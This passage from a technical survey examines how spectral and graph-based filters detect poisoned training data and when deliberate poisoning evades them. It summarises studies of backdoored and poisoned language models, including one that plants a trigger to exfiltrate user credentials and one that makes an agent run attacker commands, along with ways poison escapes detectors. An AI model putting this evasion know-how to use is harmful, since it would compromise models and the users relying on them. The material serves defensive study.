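No published study appears to have tested contextual distances or directed spectral embeddings on deliberate poison. TraceGuard's neighbour disagreement feature comes closest because it uses random walks on directed neighbour lists, though it doesn't compute eigenvectors. At a 5% false positive rate, that feature alone caught 90% and 75% of the poison in two attacks that teach a model to confuse one concept with another, and between 9% and 29% in three other attacks.

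The missing test could be run on sampled batches, as in the CLIP experiments. The contextual method should overlook a poisoned group with more than K members, but at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a batch of 2,048 contains only about two poisoned images. With K = 10, as in the half-cylinder experiment, two images could not fill each other's neighbour lists, so a random walker should rarely visit them and they should land near the origin. Sampling would make the embedding norm less effective, because it relies on the poisoned examples forming a group.

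Such a test would need k-dist on the same features as a baseline. K-dist leaves almost no room for improvement on patch triggers with ResNet-50, so clean-label poison with the ViT, where k-dist reached only 69%, would show more clearly whether the eigenvectors add anything.

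## When does deliberate poisoning defeat the assumption of a clean manifold?

Random corruption usually moves an example away from the surface that clean data lie near, but an attacker can choose where the poisoned examples go. Removing whatever looks out of place in a spectral embedding therefore works only if several premises hold:

- The poisoned examples don't form a dense patch of their own.
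- They don't lie among clean examples.
- They don't join regions that would otherwise be separate.
- They don't shape the features or directions that the detector uses to judge them.
- Most of the examples are clean.
- The clean examples really do lie near a smooth surface, without small isolated groups.

Clean data can break the last premise without any attacker.

### A dense patch of poison

An attacker adds three poisoned points, nodes 7, 8 and 9, to the original two triangles. The new points form their own triangle with edge weights of 1, and an edge of weight 0.1 joins node 7 to node 1. The two smallest non-zero eigenvalues of I − P are now 0.016 and 0.047.

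| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector for 0.016 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | −0.97 | −1 | −1 |
| Eigenvector for 0.047 | −0.95 | −1 | −0.95 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Swapping the poisoned triangle with the clean triangle 4, 5, 6 leaves the graph unchanged, so no score that uses only the graph can distinguish them. A random walker visits each node about 11% of the time. The embedding norm over the constant eigenvector and these two eigenvectors is between 0.157 and 0.168 for all nine nodes. The isolated pair in the earlier example scored 0.50 because its total degree was a third of a triangle's.

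In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters against attackers who coordinate their points. One filter removed points far from their five nearest neighbours. Another, the SVD filter, found the leading directions of the data and removed points with a large component outside them. The other three used the distance to the class centre, the position along the line between the two class centres, and the training loss. Each filter removed 5% of every class. Adding 3% poisoned data still raised the test error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. None of the older attacks they tried evaded these filters.

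This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The classifiers were also linear. But the result explains why a filter can work well on accidental errors and still fail on deliberate poisoning. Independent errors rarely fall close together, so a detector that flags isolated points can catch them.

The SVD filter fails for a slightly different reason. Suppose 300 of 10,000 examples lie 10 units outside the clean subspace. If each is displaced in its own direction, each direction gains a variance of only 100/10,000 = 0.01, too little to make it one of the filter's leading directions. If all 300 are displaced in the same direction, that direction gains a variance of 3. It may then become a leading direction, in which case the poisoned examples no longer have a large component outside the leading directions.

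A spectral signature uses the opposite rule from the SVD filter. It flags examples that lie far out along the leading direction, so it may detect a dense patch that the filter misses.

### Poison among clean examples

Filters that use learned features assume that a trained network places poisoned and clean examples in different parts of its feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption. They confirmed it for six existing backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, but showed that two new attacks, designed to keep the features mixed, largely escaped four detectors, including SCAn, which looks for two groups within a class. Each test included 150 mislabelled poisoned images.

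| Detector | Poison removed, six existing attacks | Poison removed, two new attacks | Success of the new attacks after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature | 54% to 98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% | 78% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

The new attacks succeeded on 77% and 98% of test images without any filter, so filtering achieved very little. The contrast is sharpest for SPECTRE, which removed nearly all the poison in every existing attack. Its results on those attacks are little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who designs the poison to evade such detectors.

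The silhouette score was 0.26 or higher for the existing attacks and 0.11 and 0.09 for the two new ones. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15, by which the attack scoring 0.11 was borderline and the one scoring 0.09 looked normal. The spectral signature method also discarded 15% of the examples when the data contained no poison.

The new attacks became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images rose to 1,000. But using fewer images was not enough on its own to evade detection, since SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison in an ordinary attack with only 50 poisoned images. Qi and colleagues also used the true labels to fit a boundary between the poisoned and clean features, and found that the two groups still differed somewhat, though too little for the detectors to find.

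*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) gives a more striking example of a signal that remains, in backdoored language models that reason with internal vectors instead of written text. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUC of 100% from the first reasoning step, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Two attempts to hide the signal did not lower the AUC. But the classifier needs examples already identified as triggered, which a defender facing unknown poison doesn't have. An unsupervised filter that uses only the leading eigenvectors can miss a direction that separates the two groups.

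*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) had earlier tested the spectral signature on clean-label poison in ten pairs of ImageNet classes. The target class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter removed the 135 images with the highest scores. Surprisingly, it caught none of the poisoned images in eight pairs. It caught 8 in another pair and 55 in the remaining one.

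Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching none. The poisoned images in those eight pairs must therefore have scored systematically lower than clean ones. They were probably closer to the class mean along the leading direction than many ordinary images were. The filter was even given the label of the class that contained the poison. Training usually helps the spectral signature by amplifying the trigger in the network's features. In their main experiments, though, Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the features it received stayed fixed and training could not amplify the trigger in them.

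The same difficulty can arise with text. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied poison that makes a language model more likely to reveal other people's training questions. They tested detection methods on 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. They ran three text anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and the two together, and also used a language model that rated the quality of each example. Five of these ten configurations found no poison. The highest F1 score was 0.378, from a detector run only on the answers. It caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

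Flagging 2% of these examples at random would give an F1 score of about 0.02. The language-model judge scored 0.024, which is hardly better. None of the ten configurations was spectral or used a neighbourhood graph, so such a method might still do better. The test does show that several quite different detectors can fail to distinguish poisoned text from ordinary text.

Regression models, which predict a number, have the same problem as classifiers and language models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences for these models missed poison designed to be inconspicuous, and sometimes left the model worse than no defence would have. The paper's own defence, which accounts for the model's uncertainty about each point, did better when many points were poisoned.

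### Bridges between regions

Poison can also change the embedding of the clean examples around it. In the earlier example, we can add two poisoned points, nodes 7 and 8, between the two triangles, so that 3, 7, 8 and 4 form a chain. The chain's edges have weight 1, the same as the edges within each triangle. The table gives the first non-constant eigenvector, with the nodes in order along the chain.

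| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, eigenvalue 0.031 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | – | – | −0.94 | −1 | −1 |
| After, eigenvalue 0.103 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.79 | −1 | −1 |

The sharp jump between the triangles has become a gradual slope. The next eigenvalue has also fallen, from 1.45 to 0.5, and the widest gap now comes after it. A defender who counts groups by finding this gap would find three instead of two.

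The bridge's scores depend on how many eigenvectors the defender keeps. With the constant eigenvector and the one in the table, the embedding norm is 0.06 for the poisoned points and 0.11 to 0.14 for the clean ones, so the poison has the lowest scores. Adding the next eigenvector raises the poisoned points to 0.23 and the clean ones to between 0.11 and 0.18, so the poison has the highest scores. A random walker visits each poisoned point 11% of the time, exactly as often as nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6, so a score based on visits would not distinguish the bridge from those nodes.

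Directed edges protect against a bridge only if it is sparse. In the earlier example with clusters at 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12, directed edges kept the random walker away from a lone noise point at 6. If points instead filled every whole number from 3 to 9, the data would form one evenly spaced line. Each new point would be on its neighbours' lists, and the walker could cross without any jumps.

A bridge changes the eigenvectors substantially only if it carries a large share of the walker's steps. If each cluster had a total degree of 10,000 instead of about 6, a single chain of weight 1 would carry only about 0.01% of the steps that start in a cluster, and the eigenvectors would hardly change. An attacker who can add only a few points is therefore unlikely to merge two large, well-connected regions this way, though small regions are more vulnerable. None of the poisoning studies in this section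 measured how often bridges form in real attacks, so the premise is supported here more by calculation than by experiment.

### Features and directions that the poison helps to set

A detector fitted to the data it inspects can learn the wrong definition of normal. An early example comes from internet providers, which can detect denial-of-service attacks, where a target is flooded with traffic, by recording how much data passes over every link. Normal traffic varies in only a few ways because busy hours affect many links together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these main directions of variation, and the detector raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside them.

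*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a PCA-based detector on Abilene, a US research network. The detector used four principal components and was trained on a week of measurements, taken every five minutes on 54 links. It missed 4% of simulated attacks when the training week was clean, 24% when an attacker had added misleading traffic that week, and about half when the attacker had increased the misleading traffic gradually over several weeks.

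For example, suppose normal two-dimensional traffic data has a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the detector keeps only the leading direction, which is horizontal. An attack 6 units directly above the mean is offset perpendicular to that direction, so it scores 6. If the training data had a vertical variance of 5 instead, the leading direction would be vertical. The same attack would then score 0, and some normal horizontal variation would look suspicious.

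The Davis–Kahan theorem implies that a wide gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped makes it harder to rotate the detector's subspace by poisoning the data. Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more directions did not protect the detector, perhaps because each extra direction is another one along which an attack can go undetected.

A better remedy was to estimate the directions in a way that extreme measurements can't easily influence. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) followed the first study with three poisoning schemes and a defence. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that replacing PCA with a more robust method made the detector resilient to the poisoning and gave it a much lower false positive rate on poisoned data. SPECTRE applies a similar idea to learned features, but the tests by Qi and colleagues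 show that this doesn't help much when the poisoned features are not extreme.

Poison can influence learned features more than it can influence PCA, because the network that computes the features may have trained on the poison. This often helps the defender, because training amplifies the trigger, but it also gives the attacker some control over where the poisoned examples lie in feature space. Using a public encoder that was not trained on the suspect data removes this influence, but its features may not reveal the poison, as happened in the TraceGuard tests.

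### No clean majority

Most anomaly scores treat the majority as normal. In the earlier spectral-signature example, with three clean examples at 0 and a poisoned one at 4, the poisoned example scored highest only because it was outnumbered. If the three were poisoned and the fourth were clean, the scores would be the same, and the filter would remove the only clean example.

Detectors based on learned features usually examine one class at a time, and poisoned images can be a small fraction of the dataset but most of a class. For example, 300 poisoned images are 0.6% of a 50,000-image dataset, but they would make up 60% of a class that also had 200 clean images. The overall poisoning rate therefore understates the risk to rare classes, and a defender should estimate the rate separately for each class or data source.

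Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Phantom Transfer*. Their attack uses harmless-looking training examples to give a language model a hidden bias towards a chosen person, country or religion. They measured success by asking the trained model roughly 50 questions about its favourites and counting how often it named the attacker's choice. They tested four filters based on vector representations of the text: activation clustering, the spectral signature, SPECTRE and isolation forest. The table gives the attack's success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the filtered data, with random removal of 10% of the examples for comparison.

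| Filter | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signature | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |

Activation clustering did best, with success rates 6 to 14 points below those for random removal. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so a 10-point difference in a single column could easily be due to chance. The spectral signature was no better than random removal for any of the four targets.

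The test shows that these filters can't rescue a wholly poisoned dataset, but it is weak evidence about how they would handle the same poison mixed into mostly clean data. Because there were no clean examples to keep, even a filter that ranked the examples perfectly by how much harm they did would have left only poison. The representations also came from a general-purpose sentence encoder, whereas the spectral signature, activation clustering and SPECTRE were designed for features from a model trained on the poison.

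Other results in the same study suggest that the poison would still be hard to find. A language model told exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A classifier trained on labelled poison samples sorted examples into five types, one clean and one for each of the four targets, with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with this classifier stopped the attack for one target but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three. Each example probably contains very little evidence, and the effect builds up over thousands of them, so scoring examples individually is poorly suited to this kind of poison.

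Dilution may work better against this kind of attack than against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, because Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Doubling the dataset while keeping the same poisoned share did not make it more harmful. Adding trusted clean data could therefore weaken the attack even when the defender can't identify a single poisoned example. Questioning the finished model also helped detect poisoning. A judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of a poisoned model, compared with 30% for a clean one, but did much worse when the hidden preference appeared only after a trigger.

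### Clean data that break the assumption

Rare groups are a problem because they can form the same graph as poison. Suppose nodes 7, 8 and 9 in the nine-node graph are photographs of an unusual breed of cat instead of poisoned examples. The edges are the same, so the eigenvectors and every score derived from them are the same. Any rule based on these scores will therefore either remove both the poison and the rare breed or keep both. To tell them apart, the defender needs information from outside the graph, such as where the examples came from, whether their labels are right, or what happens when a model trains without them.

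The clean data may also not lie on a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vectors that four language models assign to their tokens before any further processing. Like Anderberg and colleagues, they estimated the dimension around each point from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a smooth manifold, this dimension should stay constant as long as the radius is small enough for curvature to have little effect.

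They also tested a weaker assumption, called a fibre bundle, which allows the dimension to fall, but not rise, as the radius grows. For example, a thin sheet appears three-dimensional within a ball smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional within a larger one. Detection relies on clean data with a little noise having roughly this structure.

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle, smaller radius | Reject a fibre bundle, larger radius |
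|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Tests of individual tokens rejected the manifold assumption for only about one token in a thousand, and the weaker assumption for far fewer. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. The results for the other tokens do not confirm the assumption, because a test can miss a violation when it has too little data.

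The broader claim, that no single manifold fits all the tokens, rests on how much the estimated dimension varies. In GPT-2, at the smaller radius, it is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Large estimates are hard to interpret, because an estimate of 4,096 for at least half of the tokens in Llemma, the full dimension of the space, may mean only that the estimate reached its ceiling. Still, this much variation makes a single dimension for the whole vocabulary implausible.

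Varying dimension does limited damage to a detector. Data on several surfaces of different dimensions don't form one manifold either, but spectral clustering can often separate the surfaces. A more direct problem is that the same distance can indicate an outlier in one region and be normal in another, which the dimension-aware outlier score is designed to correct. Isolated points are harder to handle. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work that found tokens with a local dimension of 0, meaning they have no close neighbours, in most of the models. These tokens are legitimate parts of the vocabulary, but a filter based on distance to neighbours would rank them among the most suspicious.

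The study covers only input token vectors. A defender looking for poisoned documents would normally use a vector for each whole document, or features from an inner layer, and those may be smoother or more irregular than token vectors. The test works on any set of points, so the defender could run it on the features the detector will use. Finding irregular regions would show where a high anomaly score is the weakest evidence of poisoning, though it would not reveal the poison itself.

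## What can be guaranteed, and what is provably out of reach?

The guarantees for noise-resistant graphs assume random noise, but a guarantee against an attacker has to hold wherever the attacker puts the poisoned examples. Several such guarantees exist, but most only limit how far the poison can distort one result, such as an average, and don't ensure that the defender can find the poisoned examples.

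### Robust averages

Suppose the clean examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and an attacker freely chooses a small share ε of the data. A single distant point can move the ordinary mean any distance. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives an efficient method for estimating the mean with an error of at most a constant times σ√ε, given enough examples. The method finds the direction of largest variance, removes points far along it if the variance is too large for clean data, and repeats. The spectral signature method is roughly one round of this procedure.

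No method can guarantee an error much smaller than σ√ε under the same assumptions. At ε = 1%, suppose 1% of the examples lie 10σ from the rest. The correct average includes them if they are clean and excludes them if they are poisoned, and these two averages differ by 0.1σ, which is σ√ε. The dataset is the same either way, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05σ in one of the two cases.

A result in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) helps to show that the bound improves when extreme clean values are rarer. Suppose the chance that a clean measurement exceeds u falls as u^(−q), and the defender clips every measurement at a level τ. Clipping distorts the clean mean by order τ^(−(q−1)), while the poison can shift it by order ετ. Setting τ = ε^(−1/q) balances the two and gives an error of order ε^(1−1/q). For q = 4 and ε = 1%, that is about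 0.03, compared with 0.1 for √ε.

These procedures can miss all the poisoned examples close to the mean, because those examples hardly move it. That is harmless if the defender only wants to estimate the mean, but a backdoor can work without moving it.

### Communities with arbitrary nodes

Cai and Li (2015) prove a similar guarantee for networks in *Robust and Computationally Feasible Community Detection in the Presence of Arbitrary Outlier Nodes*. They assume that clean nodes link independently and are more likely to link within a community than between communities. The attacker can add nodes that link to one another and to the clean nodes in any pattern. If these outliers are few enough and the communities distinct enough, their method puts almost all clean nodes in the right community.

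Plain spectral clustering lacks this protection. It fixes only the sum of an eigenvector's squared entries, so a few nodes can account for nearly all of that sum. Suppose 1,000 clean nodes have about 10 links each, and 30 outliers all link to one another. The largest eigenvalue of the table of links is roughly 10 for the clean nodes and 29 for the outliers, so the leading eigenvector describes the outliers. Cai and Li instead solve for a table that gives every pair of nodes a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means the same community. The outliers appear in under 6% of the entries, and the cap of 1 on each entry limits their influence.

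Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, let an attacker change every link of a fraction ε of the nodes. The fraction of nodes their efficient algorithm misplaces is at most a constant times ε higher than the best method would achieve on clean data.

A neighbourhood graph doesn't meet these assumptions, because a poisoned point can displace a clean one from a neighbour list, which changes the links between clean nodes. The theorems also guarantee only that the clean nodes are grouped correctly, not that the outliers are identified.

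### Groups that don't help each other

Incompatibility clustering is meant to identify the poison. It groups examples by what a model learns from them rather than by where they lie, so poisoned examples are not protected merely because they are close together. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) measure how well a set "expands" by training a model on a random part of it and testing the model on the whole set. Two groups are incompatible if adding examples from one to the training pool never reduces the error on the other.

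If the clean and poisoned data are incompatible in this sense, and so are all their subsets, the smallest set with the lowest expansion error is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Suppose instead that the best set mixed 60 clean and 40 poisoned examples, with errors of 10% and 20%, or 14% overall. Removing the poisoned examples can't raise the error on the clean ones, so the clean examples alone would have an error of at most 10%, and the mixed set would not be the best.

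The defender still has to decide which groups are clean. Jin and colleagues train a model on each group, and each model votes for every group on which it does better than guessing, with votes weighted by group size. They prove that the vote correctly identifies the clean groups if each group is entirely clean or entirely poisoned, most of the data are clean, and models trained on clean groups do better than guessing on other clean groups but not on poisoned ones.

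Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the practical algorithm repeatedly trains on a sample and keeps the examples with the lowest loss. This algorithm is not guaranteed to find pure groups. In tests on small photographs and traffic signs, it still cut the attack's success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 cases. It did so in 50 of 55 cases when 5% of the attacked class was poisoned, and in 36 of 55 at 20%. On the standard mislabelled attack on photographs, the algorithm succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, compared with 5 for the best of three earlier defences, which included the spectral signature and activation clustering.

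The method could distinguish a rare breed of cat from poison if training on common cats helps the model classify the rare breed. If it doesn't, the vote may remove examples of the rare breed. Clean-label poison can also evade the method by improving the model's accuracy on clean examples.

### Does effective poison reveal itself?

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) claims that any effective attack is detectable. It assumes that the order of the clean examples carries no information, that the defender has a set of examples known to be clean, and that the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones.

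Their test trains one model on the clean set and one on the suspect data. For a new input, each model gives every label a p-value, which is the share of reference examples that fit at least as badly as the input would with that label. The test flags the input if no label has a p-value above a threshold under both models. Suppose a stop sign with a trigger gets these values:

| Label | Clean model | Suspect model |
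|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the clean model allows only "stop" and the suspect model only "speed limit", so the test flags the sign.

The detection guarantee follows almost directly from the paper's definition of an effective attack. An attack is effective only if the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model rules out every other label, so the two models have no plausible label in common. An attack that changes the model's top label but leaves the correct label plausible doesn't meet this definition, and the test can miss it.

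The proof must also show that such disagreements are rare on clean data. It assumes that the clean and suspect sequences are independent, but both end with the same new example, so they cannot be independent if that example is random. The result is almost the same without this assumption. At a threshold of 0.05, each model rules out the true label of a clean input at most 5% of the time if its data are clean. The chance that at least one model does so is therefore at most 10%, whether or not the sequences are independent.

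Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that effective poison must depend on the clean data, but this dependence can't distinguish poisoned data from clean data. In their setting, the suspect dataset is an altered copy of the clean one, so the two would be dependent even if the attacker had changed nothing. An attacker also doesn't need to tailor the poison to the victim's data. The attack that Souly and colleagues tested needed only public text and random tokens, although it added documents, a case that Esfandiari and colleagues' theorem excludes.

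The test performed well against effective attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered images, and the test missed 2.4% of them and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. At 0.002%, the backdoor worked on 69% of triggered images, and the test missed 48% of them. These figures measure detection on new inputs at test time, so they don't establish how well the method would clean a training set.

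Li and colleagues argue more narrowly that a small poisoned set must push the model in a shared direction to overcome a much larger clean one. To a first approximation, if an attack needs a total influence of κ from m poisoned examples, each must contribute κ/m on average. This helps explain why small attacks can leave a strong signal in the trained model, but it doesn't guarantee that the signal appears in the features a defender inspects. An attacker with thousands of examples can also make each contribution tiny.

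### Natural features that work as triggers

Graph scores can't distinguish a rare breed from a poisoned group with the same edges. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extend this point to every method that uses only the dataset in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, and the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. The same dataset could have arisen from photographs of cats that were actually wearing hats. A detector would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one.

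A model can respond to triggers that no attacker planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an unpoisoned ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". They conclude that every defence must rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and that an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Spectral detectors rely on poisoned and clean examples separating in feature space, while incompatibility clustering relies on poison not improving accuracy on clean data.

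"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. The strength of a feature is how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves when the training set gains one more such example. If the average output is 2.0 with nine examples and 2.5 with ten, the strength at nine is 0.5. The paper illustrates this on CIFAR-10 by adding a red square to 1% of the images and training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Its detector approximates feature strength with less computation, then removes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

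The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data is harder for an attacker to violate, because weakening the trigger also weakens the attack. But if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method removes valid examples and leaves the poisoned ones. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this failure because the natural feature would then make a better trigger than the attacker's.

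### When filtering is necessary

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask which learning problems allow a backdoor. They assume that there are two classes, that the learner could in principle find a correct rule, and that the poisoned examples have wrong labels. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate regions outside the clean data that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling the clean data correctly. An attacker can use this spare capacity to plant a backdoor.

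Suppose clean examples lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the sign of the first coordinate gives the class. The attacker adds examples at (−1, 0.1) with the positive label. The rule "positive if x₁ + 20x₂ > 0" fits all the clean and poisoned examples. The clean data don't restrict the weight of x₂, because x₂ is always zero there. Under the manifold assumption, the directions that clean data never use therefore make random noise visible, but they also give the attacker room for a trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lie.

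A learner that requires a wide margin can detect the problem. In the example, the clean points are 1 unit from the best boundary, but any boundary between (−1, 0) and (−1, 0.1) passes within 0.05 of one of those two points. No classifier can then fit all the data with a wide margin, which reveals that something is wrong but not which examples are responsible.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, under further assumptions, filtering out backdoor examples and learning a classifier that resists the trigger are nearly equivalent problems. A defender who can remove the poison can train a resistant classifier on the remaining data. Conversely, a resistant classifier predicts the true class of a triggered example, so the defender can find mislabelled examples by comparing their labels with its predictions. A training method that produces a resistant classifier without explicit filtering would therefore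 also give the defender a way to filter. Comparing labels with predictions doesn't reveal clean-label poison, because its labels are already correct.

### Backdoors in the model itself

Other limits concern a finished model rather than its training data. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger input. The attacker must change the function's output on that input while preserving its output on nearly all other inputs. The defender sees a function and one input, and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

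With unlimited computing time, a defender can detect a backdoor if it changes the function's answers rarely enough compared with the complexity of the functions allowed. The defender uses the suspect function to label fresh random inputs, learns a new function from those labels and compares the two functions on the suspect input. If the attacker changed one answer in a million and the defender draws 1,000 inputs, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them reveals the change, so the new function almost certainly lacks the backdoor. With limited computing time, defence is not always possible, because under cryptographic assumptions an attacker can hide the change in a sufficiently general program.

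In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the attacker controls training and can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but misclassifies slightly altered inputs, which only someone with a secret key can construct. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can manipulate the random numbers the algorithm uses. Neither result shows that someone who can only contribute training examples could hide a backdoor equally well, and a defender who trains the model and keeps the data has more to inspect.

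### What 250 documents do to the bounds

In tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model. This corresponds to ε = 0.00016% (420,000 of 260 billion tokens). For the smallest model trained on the standard amount of data, ε was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to attack Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's theory, in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor doesn't grow with the size of the clean dataset.

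A tiny ε makes guarantees about averages easy to satisfy. At 0.00016%, σ√ε is 0.13% of σ. If the 250 poisoned documents were 50σ from the clean mean, leaving them all in would shift the mean by only 0.008% of σ. An estimate could therefore be well within the bound without the defender removing any poison.

Performance on clean text is also a poor guide. Halder and colleagues prove that in smooth models the damage grows as ε², so it would be about 470 times smaller at the lower of the two rates. In the language models they trained at higher poisoning rates, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε. In either case the damage shrinks as ε falls, but the backdoor worked equally well at both rates.

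The conditions for guaranteeing that a detector finds the poison become much harder to meet. If documents were of similar length, the separation lemma behind the spectral signature would require a gap of about 1,900σ. A detector might still succeed with a smaller gap, but the lemma wouldn't guarantee it.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every behaviour. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish output before post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They left open whether such backdoors survive those stages and whether more complex ones need more poison. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

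In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often sent the credentials without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

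*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command requires even more poisoned documents. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the attack never worked after post-training. With 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts. With 50,000 documents in a corpus of the same size, the rate was only 0.8%. Each setting had a single run, so these results can't establish a precise threshold.

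Even 2,500 documents made up only 0.0005% of that corpus, so the gap required by the lemma would still exceed 1,000σ. The defender can reduce the required gap by inspecting smaller groups, because ε is the poisoned share of the examples inspected. If all 250 documents in the earlier case came from one website that supplied 10,000 documents, ε within that group would be 2.5% and the required gap about 15σ. An attacker could remove this advantage by spreading the documents over many websites.
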